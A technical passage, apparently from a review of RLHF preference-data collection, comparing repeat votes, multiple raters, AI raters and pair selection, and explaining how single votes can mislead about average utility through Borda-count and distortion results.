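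This plan works only if preference keeps rising with length. Suppose people prefer 300 words to 100 but dislike anything much longer. Thousands of votes on a 100-word and a 300-word answer would give a precise estimate of the weight on length, but the reward model would then give its highest scores to 3,000-word answers. Comparisons at many lengths would reveal the problem. One reason to collect more varied comparisons is therefore to guard against a wrong model, which matters because training moves the policy towards responses unlike those that people compared.

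*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (Zhao and Jun, 2026) gives a more general argument for repetition. The goal is a reward model that picks the right winner in every pair on a fixed list. The method estimates a range for each pair's score gap and measures how far that range extends above and below zero. It collects the next vote on the pair for which the smaller of these two distances is largest. Once a pair's whole range is on one side of zero, the pair needs no more votes, even if the range is wide.

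Suppose there are 100 pairs, each depending on a different feature. Of these, 99 have a clear winner, with a score gap of 1, and one is nearly tied, with a gap of 0.1. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, a method that reduces uncertainty equally on all pairs needs about 100/0.1² = 10,000 votes. Zhao and Jun's method needs about 100 + 1/0.1² = 200 votes, about half of them on the near-tie.

The saving is real if the goal is to get every winner right, but a mistake on a near-tie matters little for training a policy because the two responses are almost equally good. The proof also assumes that the reward model has the correct form and that every pair has a winner. If the population is evenly divided on a pair, the method could keep buying votes on it, like the adaptive rules that spend heavily on contested items.

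### What further raters add

Adding raters to each comparison helps most when votes are noisy. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) reversed 30% of the labels in four preference datasets and trained reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. In 13 of the 16 combinations of dataset and model, the reward model kept over 90% of its original accuracy. They concluded that performance is unaffected until 30–40% of labels are reversed.

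That conclusion is too generous, because guessing already gives 50% accuracy. A reward model whose accuracy falls from 70% to 63% keeps 90% of its accuracy but loses about a third of its advantage over guessing. In the worst combination, the reward model kept only 79% of its accuracy.

Shen and colleagues also found that reversed labels pushed the predicted probabilities towards 50%. If noise reverses 30% of votes, a response that would have won a share p of the votes wins 0.3 + 0.4p instead. This shift can change what a policy learns even if the reward model still picks the right winners.

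| Share of votes without noise | Share with 30% reversed | Score gap without noise | Score gap with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 54% | 0.41 | 0.16 |
| 90% | 66% | 2.20 | 0.66 |
| 99% | 70% | 4.60 | 0.83 |

A reward model trained on comparisons without noise gives about 11 times as much reward for avoiding a fault that 99% of people object to as for a touch of style that 60% prefer. Noise shrinks both reward gaps and reduces their ratio to about five, so a policy could more easily make up for a serious fault with several small improvements in style. Adding comparisons would only measure these reduced gaps more precisely. Training on majority votes from three raters would widen both gaps but leave the ratio at about five. To correct for the noise, developers need to know how often raters make mistakes, and votes from different people don't show this by themselves because people also differ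 in taste.

Several votes on a comparison can also suggest how strong a preference is. *ResponseRank* treats agreement between raters as a rough signal of strength and trains the reward model to give larger score gaps to comparisons with more agreement. It can also use other signals, such as how quickly a rater answered, which requires no extra votes. In simulations with response times, it needed 61–83% as much data to match standard training. Agreement is an imperfect signal, however, because four people who each slightly prefer the same response will agree completely.

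### Datasets with several raters

Many preference datasets have only one vote per comparison. In HH-RLHF, which Anthropic released in 2022, the person chatting with the model chose between two replies. Shen and colleagues describe a more recent move towards smaller, carefully annotated datasets, often with several raters.

MultiPref has four votes on each of about 10,000 comparisons, and HelpSteer2 has three to five on each of about 12,000, which made it possible to study how raters disagree. *Diverging Preferences* counts a comparison as diverging if raters preferred different responses and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of comparisons in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 were diverging. The researchers restored about 2,000 comparisons with high disagreement that the public version of HelpSteer2 had left out.

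They then read samples of these comparisons and sorted them by the likely cause of disagreement. The table shows some of the causes, and one comparison could have several.

| Likely cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| One response was longer or more detailed | 38% | 44% |
| The responses used different formatting | 20% | 32% |
| The prompt could mean different things | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
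| One response assumed more expertise | 10% | 10% |
| Errors that raters missed or weighed differently | 14% | 24% |

The researchers concluded that most disagreement reflects individual preferences rather than rater mistakes. The table supports this less firmly than they suggest, because two responses nearly always differ in length or format, so a reader can find a plausible reason for almost any split vote. The amount of disagreement doesn't show which explanation is right either. If four raters had identical tastes and each picked the wrong response 10% of the time, they would still disagree on 34% of comparisons.

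Some of the disagreement was strong, though. In 11% of MultiPref comparisons and 15% of HelpSteer2 comparisons, at least one rater considered the first response significantly better and another considered the second significantly better.

The researchers also trained reward models on each dataset, once on merged labels and once on every individual vote. Ideally, a reward model would score two responses far apart when raters agree on which is better and close together when raters are divided. One of the models trained on merged HelpSteer2 scores predicted ratings on the dataset's five-point scale. Its average gap was 1.57 points when raters agreed on a winner and 0.86 when most of them called a tie. When raters had significant preferences in opposite directions, the gap was 1.34, almost as large as when they agreed. A policy trained on these scores would learn to strongly favor the responses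 that one group of raters preferred.

Training on all the votes made the reward models less confident. On MultiPref comparisons with an agreed winner, for example, the average predicted probability for the higher-scoring response fell from 79% to 67%. But the models still treated diverging comparisons much like agreed ones, so buying several votes and keeping them all is not enough to distinguish the two if the reward model gives each response a single score.

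A reward model that predicts a range of scores for each response was better than standard reward models at distinguishing comparisons on which raters disagree from those on which they agree, with an area under the ROC curve 0.16 higher. Training it required data in which some comparisons have several votes. Even knowing how the votes divide may not be enough to tell which response has the higher average utility.

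These experiments used the same comparisons throughout, so they don't show how to divide a budget. A direct test would keep the total number of votes fixed and vary the number of raters per comparison. Researchers could easily do this with MultiPref by training one reward model on 10,000 comparisons with one vote each and another on 2,500 with four votes each, then comparing the reward models and the policies trained with them. *Diverging Preferences* doesn't include this test, and neither do Aouad and colleagues or Shen and colleagues. The closest evidence is from Chen, Yu and Bowman's tests on language classifiers, where one vote per item did better, but nobody optimised a policy against those classifiers.

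### More comparisons or better ones

A larger dataset doesn't always produce a better reward model. Shen and colleagues found that reward models trained on 10,000 comparisons from a safety dataset did better on a general benchmark than those trained on 140,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF. Adding data from the same source often made little difference on that benchmark and sometimes made results worse.

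*Skywork-Reward-V2* shows the same thing on a far larger scale. The project gathered 40 million comparisons, mostly from public datasets, and kept 26 million after checking them. In an early version, adding 12 million unchecked comparisons didn't improve on the initial reward model. But a model trained on about 290,000 checked comparisons, 1.8% of the data at that stage, beat the best earlier open reward model, which was almost nine times as large.

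The checking began with a small set of comparisons that people had labelled carefully. The researchers repeated these steps eight times:

1. Train a reward model and test it on the human-labelled comparisons.
2. Find up to eight new comparisons similar to each one it got wrong, and fewer for those it got right with confidence.
3. Ask several AI models to label the new comparisons, showing them similar examples that people had labelled.
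4. Add more human labels and start again.

The resulting reward model then helped check the remaining millions of comparisons without further human votes. Adding some discarded comparisons back with their labels reversed raised the final model's average score on seven benchmarks from 85.8 to 88.6. This suggests that many of the original labels were errors rather than differences in taste.

How people voted mattered a lot. One experiment started with a reward model that scored 71.0 and had the same raters check three similar sets of comparisons in different ways.

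| What raters had to work with | Score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and both responses | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| Also notes on the task and what a good answer needs | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| Also search engines, AI assistants and a full protocol | 74.2 | 3.2 |

The full protocol gave eight times the gain of the basic task. Spending more on each vote is therefore a third option, and it can correct a shared bias that new comparisons or extra raters would not remove. For example, a hundred people who judge a medical answer by how confident it sounds will be less useful than one person who looks up the facts. The experiment's results don't include the cost of each kind of vote, so we can't tell which gave the best value.

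It also can't show how helpful checking would be for matters of taste. Annotators can use search engines to check whether an answer is correct, but not whether it is too long. *Skywork-Reward-V2* cites a related study in which more data improved reward models' judgements on objective tasks but not on subjective ones.

### Choosing which pairs to compare

Generating responses is usually much cheaper than asking people to judge them. A project can therefore generate many responses to each prompt and pay for votes only on the most useful pairs. Eight responses to one prompt give 28 possible pairs to choose from, without anyone writing new prompts.

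Han and colleagues choose pairs by their expected effect on the final policy. They consider direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. They prove that the policy's shortfall from the best possible one is roughly proportional to

tr(I Σ⁻¹)/n,

where n is the number of votes. The matrix I describes how much an error in each direction would harm the policy, and Σ describes how much an average vote reveals about each direction. The trace, tr, adds up the diagonal entries of the product. The formula is large when the comparisons say little about something that matters to the policy. A project can estimate both matrices from the starting model before anyone votes.

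In simulations, Han and colleagues' method needed fewer votes than choosing pairs at random. Choosing the responses the starting model produced most often did badly, and extra votes hardly helped. Han and colleagues then fine-tuned language models in two tests. In one, they chose one pair from the eight responses to each of 175 film-review prompts. In the other, they selected 50% or 60% of the 160,800 comparisons in HH-RLHF. In both tests, their selections produced better policies than arbitrary selections did. Each selected comparison had only one vote, so the gains came from better coverage rather than repeated votes on the same pair.

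Another common approach is to generate several responses and pair the best one with another. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that generating more candidates has opposing effects. The winner tends to beat the other response more clearly, which makes the comparison easier to learn from. But nearly all the comparisons then involve excellent responses, so the reward model learns less about the difference between poor and average ones.

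One recommendation is to use many candidate responses when comparisons are scarce and few when comparisons are plentiful. In one experiment, 2,048 comparisons that each used the best of 16 responses gave the same accuracy as 8,192 ordinary pairs. In a simulation with 131,072 comparisons, ordinary pairs did up to 10% better than choosing the best of eight, but this advantage didn't appear with real prompts.

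The apparent saving from 16 candidates may disappear when people do the judging, because finding the best response also takes votes. A knockout tournament among 16 responses takes 15 comparisons, not the four that Pukdee and colleagues give, which is the number of rounds. Choosing 2,048 winners this way would therefore take 30,720 votes. The approach saves human effort only if raters can spot the best response quickly, as they may with images, or if an AI model does the first selection.

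Projects can also choose pairs as the votes arrive. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, simulated votes on 100 items with known values. Their best method works in rounds and pairs items whose results are hard to predict. Comparing random pairs, the usual method, took over 17,500 votes to do better than this method did with fewer than 2,500. However, they ranked a fixed list, and a reward model has to score responses that nobody has compared.

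The evidence for choosing pairs is weakened because most of these experiments used simulated raters or reward models that applied one consistent standard. With real people, the pairs that look most informative may be the ones on which tastes differ, and a single vote on each would then depend more on who voted than on the responses. Choosing pairs also matters less for some models. When Shen and colleagues selected comparisons with clearly different responses, their smallest reward model often improved, but those with a billion parameters or more hardly changed.

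### AI raters

AI votes make broad coverage affordable. If an AI vote costs less than a cent and a human vote costs $1, a $30,000 budget buys 30,000 human votes or over three million AI votes.

Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, tested a cheap way to extend human votes to more comparisons. They trained a small language model on 30% of the human votes in a dataset and used it to label the rest. They then trained a larger model on those labels, giving each comparison a weight of

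2σ(score gap) − 1.

A gap of 0 gives a weight of 0, a gap of 1 gives 0.46, and a gap of 3 gives 0.91, so comparisons on which the small model was unsure had little influence. On HH-RLHF, the resulting policy did better than one trained on human votes alone, even when the small model had only 125 million parameters. The method still did better when it used only 20% of the human votes.

The small model pooled votes from similar comparisons, which removes some of the noise in single votes, and the weights then favoured clear cases, so the result doesn't mean that the model understood people's preferences better than people did. The same process can also remove minority tastes, because the small model is often unsure about the comparisons that divide people. Afzali and colleagues ran each experiment only once. They also used another reward model to score the results, so their test would miss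 any bias the AI models shared.

AI votes are cheap, and if generating a pair of responses costs more than a vote, the formula for the best K can favour asking several AI raters about each comparison. But the formula assumes independent votes, and AI models trained on similar data may make similar mistakes. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the earlier formula for the design effect implies that three votes are worth only 1.5 independent ones, ten are worth 1.8, and no number of votes is worth more than two independent ones.

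*Skywork-Reward-V2* suggests that agreement among AI raters can be a poor substitute for human judgement. The study asked several AI models for several answers each and merged the answers into labels. Checking the data with only these labels raised the reward model's score by 0.1 points, while human checking raised it by 2.3. Showing the AI models similar examples labelled by people raised the score by 0.9 points more than using them without such examples.

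Biases that AI raters share are especially harmful when a policy trains on their votes. If every AI rater slightly favours long answers, the same bias will run through all three million votes, and the policy will learn to write at length. A project can check for this by asking people to vote on a random sample of the same comparisons. With 1,000 human votes, it could estimate how often people choose the longer answer to within about three percentage points. If people choose it 52% of the time and the AI raters choose it 65% of the time, the developers need to correct the AI votes before training on them.

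## What one vote per person reveals about average utility

Even if the raters are a perfectly representative sample and each votes once with care, a majority can prefer the response with the lower average utility. Collecting more votes then only increases confidence in the wrong answer.

### A strong minority and a mild majority

Suppose everyone votes according to the Bradley–Terry model with β = 4, and the population consists of two groups.

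| Group | Value of A | Value of B | Chance of voting for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of people | 1 | 0 | 98.2% |
| 70% of people | 0 | 0.25 | 26.9% |
| Everyone | 0.30 | 0.175 | 48.3% |

A's average utility is 0.125 higher than B's, but A wins only 48.3% of votes because the logistic curve flattens as preferences get stronger. The minority's preference is four times as strong as the majority's, but it moves the chance of voting for A only about twice as far from 50% (48.2 percentage points instead of 23.1). The minority therefore adds 0.3 × 48.2 = 14.5 points to A's share, and the majority subtracts 0.7 × 23.1 = 16.2.

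Adding raters to the same pair only gives a more exact measurement of the 48.3% of people who choose A. A would win a vote among 101 randomly chosen people 37% of the time, among 1,001 people 14% of the time, and among 10,001 people 0.03% of the time.

More consistent raters would make matters worse. A would win 52.9% of votes with β = 2, but only 30.5% with β = 20. When β is low, only people with weak preferences vote almost at random, so the vote shares partly reflect how strong preferences are. If everyone always voted for the response they valued more, the vote shares would no longer reflect strength at all. Majority labels also push the result further towards B, since a majority of three raters would pick A only 47.4% of the time.

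*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives a more concrete case. A company asks high school students which answers from its college admissions chatbot they find helpful. Most of its customers come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot learns to leave it out, which slightly improves the answers for most students but seriously harms those who need the money.

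### Why more comparisons need not help

Knowing that β was 4 would not let a statistician correct for the flattened curve, because a very different population would produce the same votes. If everyone valued B above A by 0.017, A would also win 48.3% of votes, but B would have the higher average utility, not A as in the divided population.

With one vote per person, each vote on this pair is an independent draw with a 48.3% chance of going to A, whichever population the raters come from. Any set of votes is equally likely in both populations, so a method that gives the right answer for one gives the wrong answer for the other. Asking each person to repeat the comparison would distinguish the populations, because most of the strong minority would choose A every time. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* works out how many repeats are necessary.

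Comparisons with other responses may not help either. Gölz and colleagues construct a population in which every pair of responses splits the votes evenly. In a version with 100 responses and β = 4, about 9.4% of people value one special response at 1 and every other response at 0. The other 90.6% value the special response at 0 and every other response at 0.05. The special response has an average utility of 0.094, about twice the 0.045 of any other, but it wins exactly half its votes against each of them. The other responses also split evenly among themselves. Even with unlimited votes on all 4,950 pairs, a project would have only a 1% chance of guessing which response is special.

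The problem would disappear if the curve were a straight line. If a person's chance of voting for A were 50% plus half the gap in utility, A would win 56.25% of votes in the first example, and the excess over 50% would be half of A's average advantage. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, point out that for any curve that isn't straight, two populations can produce identical vote shares but differ in average utility. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved a similar result for people who always choose the response they value more.

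### What standard training recovers

Siththaranjan and colleagues showed that standard training ranks responses by *Borda count* rather than average utility. A response's Borda count is the share of comparisons it wins against randomly drawn alternatives. The name comes from an 18th-century voting rule.

Training raises a response's score if the response wins more often than the reward model predicts, and lowers it if the response wins less often. By the end of training, the predicted share of wins equals the actual share for every response. Since all the responses face the same mix of opponents, a response that wins a larger share must have a higher score.

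This argument assumes unlimited data and a reward model that can give every response any score. Actual reward models use the same parameters to score all responses, which can cause further errors. Halpern and colleagues describe a case in which every rater prefers one response but the trained reward model scores the other higher.

The Borda count tends to favour compromises. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, give an example about summary length. The table shows it on a scale from 0 to 1, with β = 4 and three groups of equal size.

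| Group | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes long summaries | 0 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Likes short summaries | 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Slightly prefers medium ones | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Average utility | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.33 |

The medium summary has the lowest average utility, but it wins 50.3% of votes against each of the others, so standard training ranks it first.

The ranking also depends on which responses the project samples. In another example from Shirali and colleagues, two groups of equal size judge three responses on a longer scale, with β = 1. The first group values X at 6, Y at 1 and Z at 4, and the second values X at 3, Y at 9 and Z at 4, so Y has the highest average. Y narrowly beats X with 50.2% of votes, but X gets 57% of votes against Z, while Y gets 52%. If Z makes up 2% of the sampled responses, standard training ranks Y first. If Z makes up 4%, it ranks X first, however many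 votes the project collects.

Buying new comparisons can therefore change the ranking that the reward model converges to, as well as making it more precise. A batch of near-identical responses has the same effect as extra copies of Z. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives a response less weight when the data contain many similar ones, but someone still has to decide what counts as similar.

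Shirali and colleagues checked how often this matters by estimating utilities from 19 Pew Research Center surveys. In 306 of 1,519 questions, a different mix of alternatives could change the Borda ranking of the answers, and in 136 it could change the top answer. The estimates assume a particular model of choice and treat everyone in a group as alike, so these figures are rough.

### How much average utility can be lost

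Choosing the wrong response matters little if the two are almost equally good. Gölz and colleagues therefore measure how much average utility a training method can lose. For each population, they divide the highest average utility any policy could achieve by the average utility of the policy the method produces. The method's *distortion* is this ratio in the worst case over all populations. In the 30–70 example, a method that picks B yields an average utility of 0.175 when 0.30 was possible, a ratio of 1.71.

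They proved that, with one comparison per person, no method can guarantee a distortion lower than

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)),

when there are many possible responses. For large β this is close to β/2. The limit applies even with infinitely many people, and the population with the special response shows where it comes from.

*Nash learning from human feedback* reaches this limit. It treats training as a game between two policies rather than scoring responses. Each policy tries to produce the response that people are more likely to prefer, and the method looks for a policy that no other policy can beat on average. If no single response beats all the others, the result can be a mixture of several.

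RLHF does worse. If the policy may move any distance from its starting model, RLHF chooses the response with the highest Borda count. Its distortion is then at least about β when β is large, and at most the square of the limit above.

| β | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Upper bound for RLHF with no limit on movement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 4 | 2.07 | 4.30 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 100 |

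Nobody knows the right β for chatbot responses, but a rough range can be estimated. When utilities run from 0 to 1, β determines how often people vote against the strongest preference they could have. If that happens between 0.1% and 2% of the time, β is between about 4 and 7, and the lowest distortion that any method can guarantee is between about 2.1 and 3.5. Most populations would lose much less than this, because distortion describes the worst case.

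RLHF does far worse when the policy can move only a limited distance, as is usually the case in practice. Its distortion can then grow exponentially with β. The example behind this result has three responses and is shown here with β = 4.

| Group | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| 93% of people | 0.25 | 0 | 1 |
| 7% of people | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average utility | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.93 |

Suppose 98% of the sampled responses are E, but the starting model almost never produces E and the policy can't move far enough to learn it. That leaves a choice between C and D. People prefer C to D 68% of the time, but the data contain hardly any comparisons between them. Against E, D wins 8.5% of votes and C wins 7.9%, so the reward model scores D above C, and training shifts the policy towards the worse response. Nash learning uses the direct comparison between C and D, so it avoids this mistake.

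Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, reply that the exponential growth happens because people compared different responses from those the starting model produces, and that it isn't a basic property of RLHF. They analysed a version of RLHF that caps the reward model's scores. When the comparisons come from the starting model, this version's distortion grows only in proportion to β, which no method can beat by more than a constant factor. The loss is also fairly moderate unless the mismatch is extreme, so they conclude that RLHF doesn't usually break down just because users disagree.

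This reply answers the most alarming result, but the general limit still holds. The reply is also another reason for projects to buy comparisons of new responses from the model they are about to train.

### Getting the order right with single votes

Single votes can still rank responses correctly by average utility if people's preferences are symmetric around the average, as *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) assumes. Symmetry means that for every person who values a response 0.3 more than average, another values it 0.3 less. If responses A and B have the same average utility, these differences cancel and the votes split evenly. If A's average is higher, A wins more than half the votes.

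Under this assumption, the winner of each majority vote has the higher average utility. But standard training can still get the order wrong, because it fits a single set of scores to the exact vote shares on all comparisons. Aouad and colleagues show how this discounts strong preferences when a response's score is a weighted sum of its features. If the differences between responses follow a normal distribution, the fitted weights are a weighted average of individual people's weights. Each person counts in proportion to their average p(1 − p) across comparisons, where p is their chance of choosing one of the two responses. Someone who splits 73–27 on a typical comparison counts about 10 times as much as someone who splits 98–2.

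The *sign estimator* changes the loss so that the fitted scores agree with as many votes as possible, rather than matching vote shares. It needs only one vote per comparison and no record of who cast it. Its error shrinks with the cube root of the number of votes, so halving the error takes about eight times as many votes, compared with four times for most estimates.

Aouad and colleagues tested the sign estimator on 200 "digital twins", AI personas built from long interviews with real people. GPT-4o-mini estimated how likely each persona was to prefer one answer to the other in 43,834 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data. The researchers fitted a set of feature weights to each persona and used the average of these weights as the ground truth.

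| Measure | Standard training | Sign estimator |
|---|---|---|
| Angle between the estimated and true average weights | 63° | 41° |
| Pairs on which the estimate picks the wrong response | 12% | 8% |

The gains are encouraging because nothing forced the personas' preferences to be symmetric. However, one AI model simulated all the votes, and the researchers didn't train a policy on the results.

In the 30–70 example, the sign estimator would choose B, the majority's preference, even though A has higher average utility. A's average advantage is 0.125, but its advantage is 0.875 above that average for 30% of people and 0.375 below it for the other 70%, which is far from symmetric. The estimator would probably also leave out the Pell Grant. The symmetry assumption therefore fails in the kind of case that makes average utility attractive, where a minority has much more at stake than everyone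 else.

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, standard training also gives the right order by itself if people's departures from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every response. That assumption is plausible for slips in judgement but less so for taste, because some responses are more divisive than others.

Another way around the problem is to also record how long each person takes to vote. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) assumes that people gather evidence until it clearly favours one response, so they decide faster when their preferences are strong. In the 30–70 example, this model implies that the minority would decide about twice as fast as the majority, while everyone would be slow in the lukewarm population that produces the same vote shares. The paper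 proves that choices and response times together reveal the average preference, even with one anonymous vote per person.

This method assumes that everyone needs the same amount of evidence before deciding. Otherwise, cautious raters would seem indifferent and hasty ones would seem to have strong preferences. The researchers tested it on simulated data and on people's choices between payments at different times. Votes on chatbot answers may be harder to interpret because raters spend much of their time reading, although the paper discusses an adjustment for this.

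Numerical ratings would be simpler still if they measured utility on a common scale. Each person could rate one response, and the average rating would estimate average utility directly. In practice, two people who get the same utility from a response may rate it 7 and 9 out of 10.

### Whether average utility is the right target

Saying that the minority in the first example cares four times as much as the majority assumes that we can compare how strongly different people hold their preferences. Someone who rejects such comparisons has no reason to call B the wrong answer.

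Shirali and colleagues defend average utility because most alternatives depend on information that comparison data lacks. Comparisons reveal only the gaps between a person's utilities for different responses, so adding the same amount to all of that person's utilities doesn't change the data. Suppose Ana values A at 0.6 and B at 0.3, while Ben values A at 0.2 and B at 0.4. A rule that maximises the utility of the worse-off person chooses B, which gives a minimum of 0.3 instead of 0.2. If 0.5 is added to both of Ben's values, the same rule chooses A. Average utility is higher for A in both cases. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under weak conditions, only weighted sums of people's utilities avoid this problem, and they consider equal weights the natural choice.

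But a goal isn't wrong just because comparisons are poor evidence for it. Halpern and colleagues give an example in which one response has a utility of 2 for everyone, and another has 3 for half the people and 1 for the rest. The averages are equal, but many people would choose the first as fairer. Shirali and colleagues themselves describe the choice of target as a social and policy question, and accept that a policymaker might give more weight to disadvantaged people.

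Giving strong preferences their full weight is also risky, because a small group that felt intensely enough about an answer could outweigh a large majority. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous. Methods that reward intensity may also encourage people to exaggerate, although voters can sometimes gain under the Borda count too, by misreporting their order of preference.

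Single votes can be insufficient even for a team that rejects average utility. For example, a team that wants to avoid polarising responses has to know whether an even split comes from indifference or from strong opposing views, and single votes don't show this.

Single votes are enough if a company wants the response that wins the most votes, because a representative sample of them estimates each vote share without bias. B is then the right answer in the 30–70 example. Nash learning also needs only these vote shares.

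The option that wins most votes may still not be the one most people prefer. Suppose 60% of people prefer B by 0.05 and 40% prefer A by 1, again with β = 4. The 60% vote almost at random, so A wins 66% of the votes. Single votes reliably show the majority's underlying preference only if people seldom vote against their own preferences, or do so equally often on both sides.

With a proportional target, the policy would give each response about as often as people choose it. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) argues that standard RLHF can instead lead to "preference collapse", in which the policy virtually ignores minority preferences. It proposes a training method that matches the reward model's preference distribution. In the 30–70 example, a matching policy would give A 48.3% of the time and B 51.7%. Its average utility would be 0.235, compared with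 0.175 from always giving B and 0.30 from always giving A, but chance would decide which users got the response they wanted.

Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, use one comparison per person to train a policy that can respond differently to different groups. The policy achieves the best possible distortion limit for every group at once, even when the groups overlap. If nearly everyone in a group has the same favourite response, and the policy is allowed to give it, the group's distortion approaches 1, so almost no average utility is lost.

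They tested this on people's ratings of four coffees, training on one simulated comparison per person and measuring the result with separate ratings. The average distortion for the worst-served group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning, which treated everyone alike. For the admissions chatbot, a policy like this could mention the Pell Grant to low-income students and leave it out for others, provided the company knew which students had low incomes and had enough votes from each group.

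## Asking the same person more than once

If everyone in the 30–70 example voted twice, about 71% of people would choose the same response both times. In the lukewarm population that produces the same single votes, only 50% would. A hundred people voting twice would nearly always be enough to tell these populations apart.

A project can assign each comparison to one person and ask that person to vote on it several times. Each repeat vote uses budget that could go to a new comparison or a new rater.

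Even two votes from each person may not show which response has the higher average utility. Suppose half of a population values A above B by 0.36, and the other half values B above A by 0.42. The table compares this population with the other two, again with β = 4.

| Population | A's average advantage | Chance of choosing A once | Twice in a row | Three times in a row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% strongly for A, 70% mildly for B | +0.125 | 48.3% | 34.0% | 29.8% |
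| Half for A by 0.36, half for B by 0.42 | −0.030 | 48.3% | 34.0% | 26.7% |
| Everyone for B by 0.017 | −0.017 | 48.3% | 23.3% | 11.3% |

A has the higher average utility in the 30–70 population and the lower one in the evenly divided population. Two votes per person give identical results in both populations, but a third vote distinguishes them.

### Linking two votes by the same person

Shirali and colleagues found a use for pairs of votes that concern different comparisons, as long as the developers know that one person cast both. Standard training predicts A's share of the votes from the average preference alone. Their correction also allows for how much people differ:

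share for A ≈ σ(m) + ½σ″(m)V.

Here m is the average of β(u(A) − u(B)) over people, V is its variance, and σ″ measures how the logistic curve bends. If A has the higher average utility, σ″ is negative, so more variation between people lowers A's predicted share. The reward model or policy can then score A higher than A's votes alone would indicate.

The usual estimation methods provably cannot recover V from anonymous votes. If each person's votes are linked, developers can train a model to predict how one person would vote on any two comparisons. They can then enter the same comparison twice to estimate how consistently individuals would choose. Nobody has to vote on the same comparison twice, but the model has to generalise from pairs of different comparisons to pairs of identical ones.

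The correction is only approximate. In the 30–70 example, standard training would predict from the true average preference that A wins 62% of votes. The correction lowers this to 57%, still well above the actual 48%, because its formula for V captures only about a third of the real variance when preferences are this strong. This may be why Shirali and colleagues got better results when they multiplied the correction by a factor greater than one. In their simulation with three groups, standard training favoured a compromise response, while the corrected version favoured the responses with the highest average utility.

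### When every group votes on every comparison

Richer data makes an exact method possible. Suppose the population consists of equally common types of people, and one person of each type votes on every comparison. For this case, Shirali and colleagues constructed a training loss that leads to the policy with the highest average utility, given enough data. But the loss uses only the comparisons on which every type agrees.

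Under the Bradley–Terry model, each person's odds of choosing A over B are e raised to the power β(u(A) − u(B)). Multiplying the odds for all the types gives

(chance that all choose A) / (chance that all choose B) = exp(sum of β(u(A) − u(B)) over types).

The sum is the average preference multiplied by the number of types, so unanimous votes reveal the average directly.

Split votes don't have this property, because the chance that one type chooses A while the rest choose B depends on how strongly that type prefers A. If its preference strengthened while another type's weakened by the same amount, the frequency of such splits would change but the average would not. A loss that learned from the splits would then move the policy even though the best policy hadn't changed. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types, any loss that trains the policy directly and finds the best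 one has to ignore split votes.

Using only unanimous votes can waste almost the whole budget. If ten types represent the 30–70 population, three strongly for A and seven mildly for B, unanimous votes for A would be about 148 times as common as unanimous votes for B, so the method would correctly favour A. But only about one comparison in 10,000 would get a unanimous vote. A budget of 30,000 votes covers 3,000 comparisons at ten votes each, and most likely none of them would be usable.

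Shirali and colleagues tested the method on chatbot comparisons with three simulated types of rater, who preferred long, short and medium-length text. They sampled votes from all three types until all three agreed, then trained on the agreed answer. The resulting reward model matched the true average preference on 93.9% of test comparisons, compared with 89.6% for standard training on one vote from a random type. For policies trained directly, the figures were 71.7% and 67.4%. These comparisons don't account for the extra votes the method needs. Every agreed label took at least three votes, and a comparison on which each type was equally likely to choose either response would take 12 on average.

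They suggest a more practical method for projects where each rater's type is known. The project trains a separate reward model for each type, averages the models' scores, and uses the average to relabel the comparisons. This method also uses the split votes, but it needs enough data to train every reward model.

### How many votes each person must cast

*How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, by Aiyer and Shao, works out how many votes a project needs from each person when the project knows nothing about people's types. The aim is to rank AI models by average utility over people and tasks. Each sampled person compares two models' answers on one task d times, so d − 1 of the votes are repeats. Δ is the smallest difference in average utility that the ranking has to get right.

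An obvious method is to estimate each person's preference separately and average the estimates. If someone chooses A in w of d votes, the estimated gap in utility is (1/β) ln(w/(d − w)). The method limits this estimate to between −1 and 1 because utilities run from 0 to 1.

The limit introduces a bias. Someone in the strong minority, whose true gap is 1, has an 83% chance of choosing A in all ten votes, which gives an estimate of 1. Choosing A nine times gives 0.55. The estimate can fall below 1 but never above it, so it averages about 0.92. Adding people doesn't reduce the bias, because it is the same for everyone with the same preference. In the worst case, the number of votes per person has to grow in proportion to 1/Δ², so halving Δ quadruples it.

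Aiyer and Shao avoid this by replacing the logarithm with harmonic numbers. H_n is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n, and H_0 is 0. The estimate for each person becomes

(H_w − H_(d−w)) / β.

This works because a person's true gap in utility equals an infinite sum,

(1/β) × Σ (p^k − (1 − p)^k)/k, for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on,

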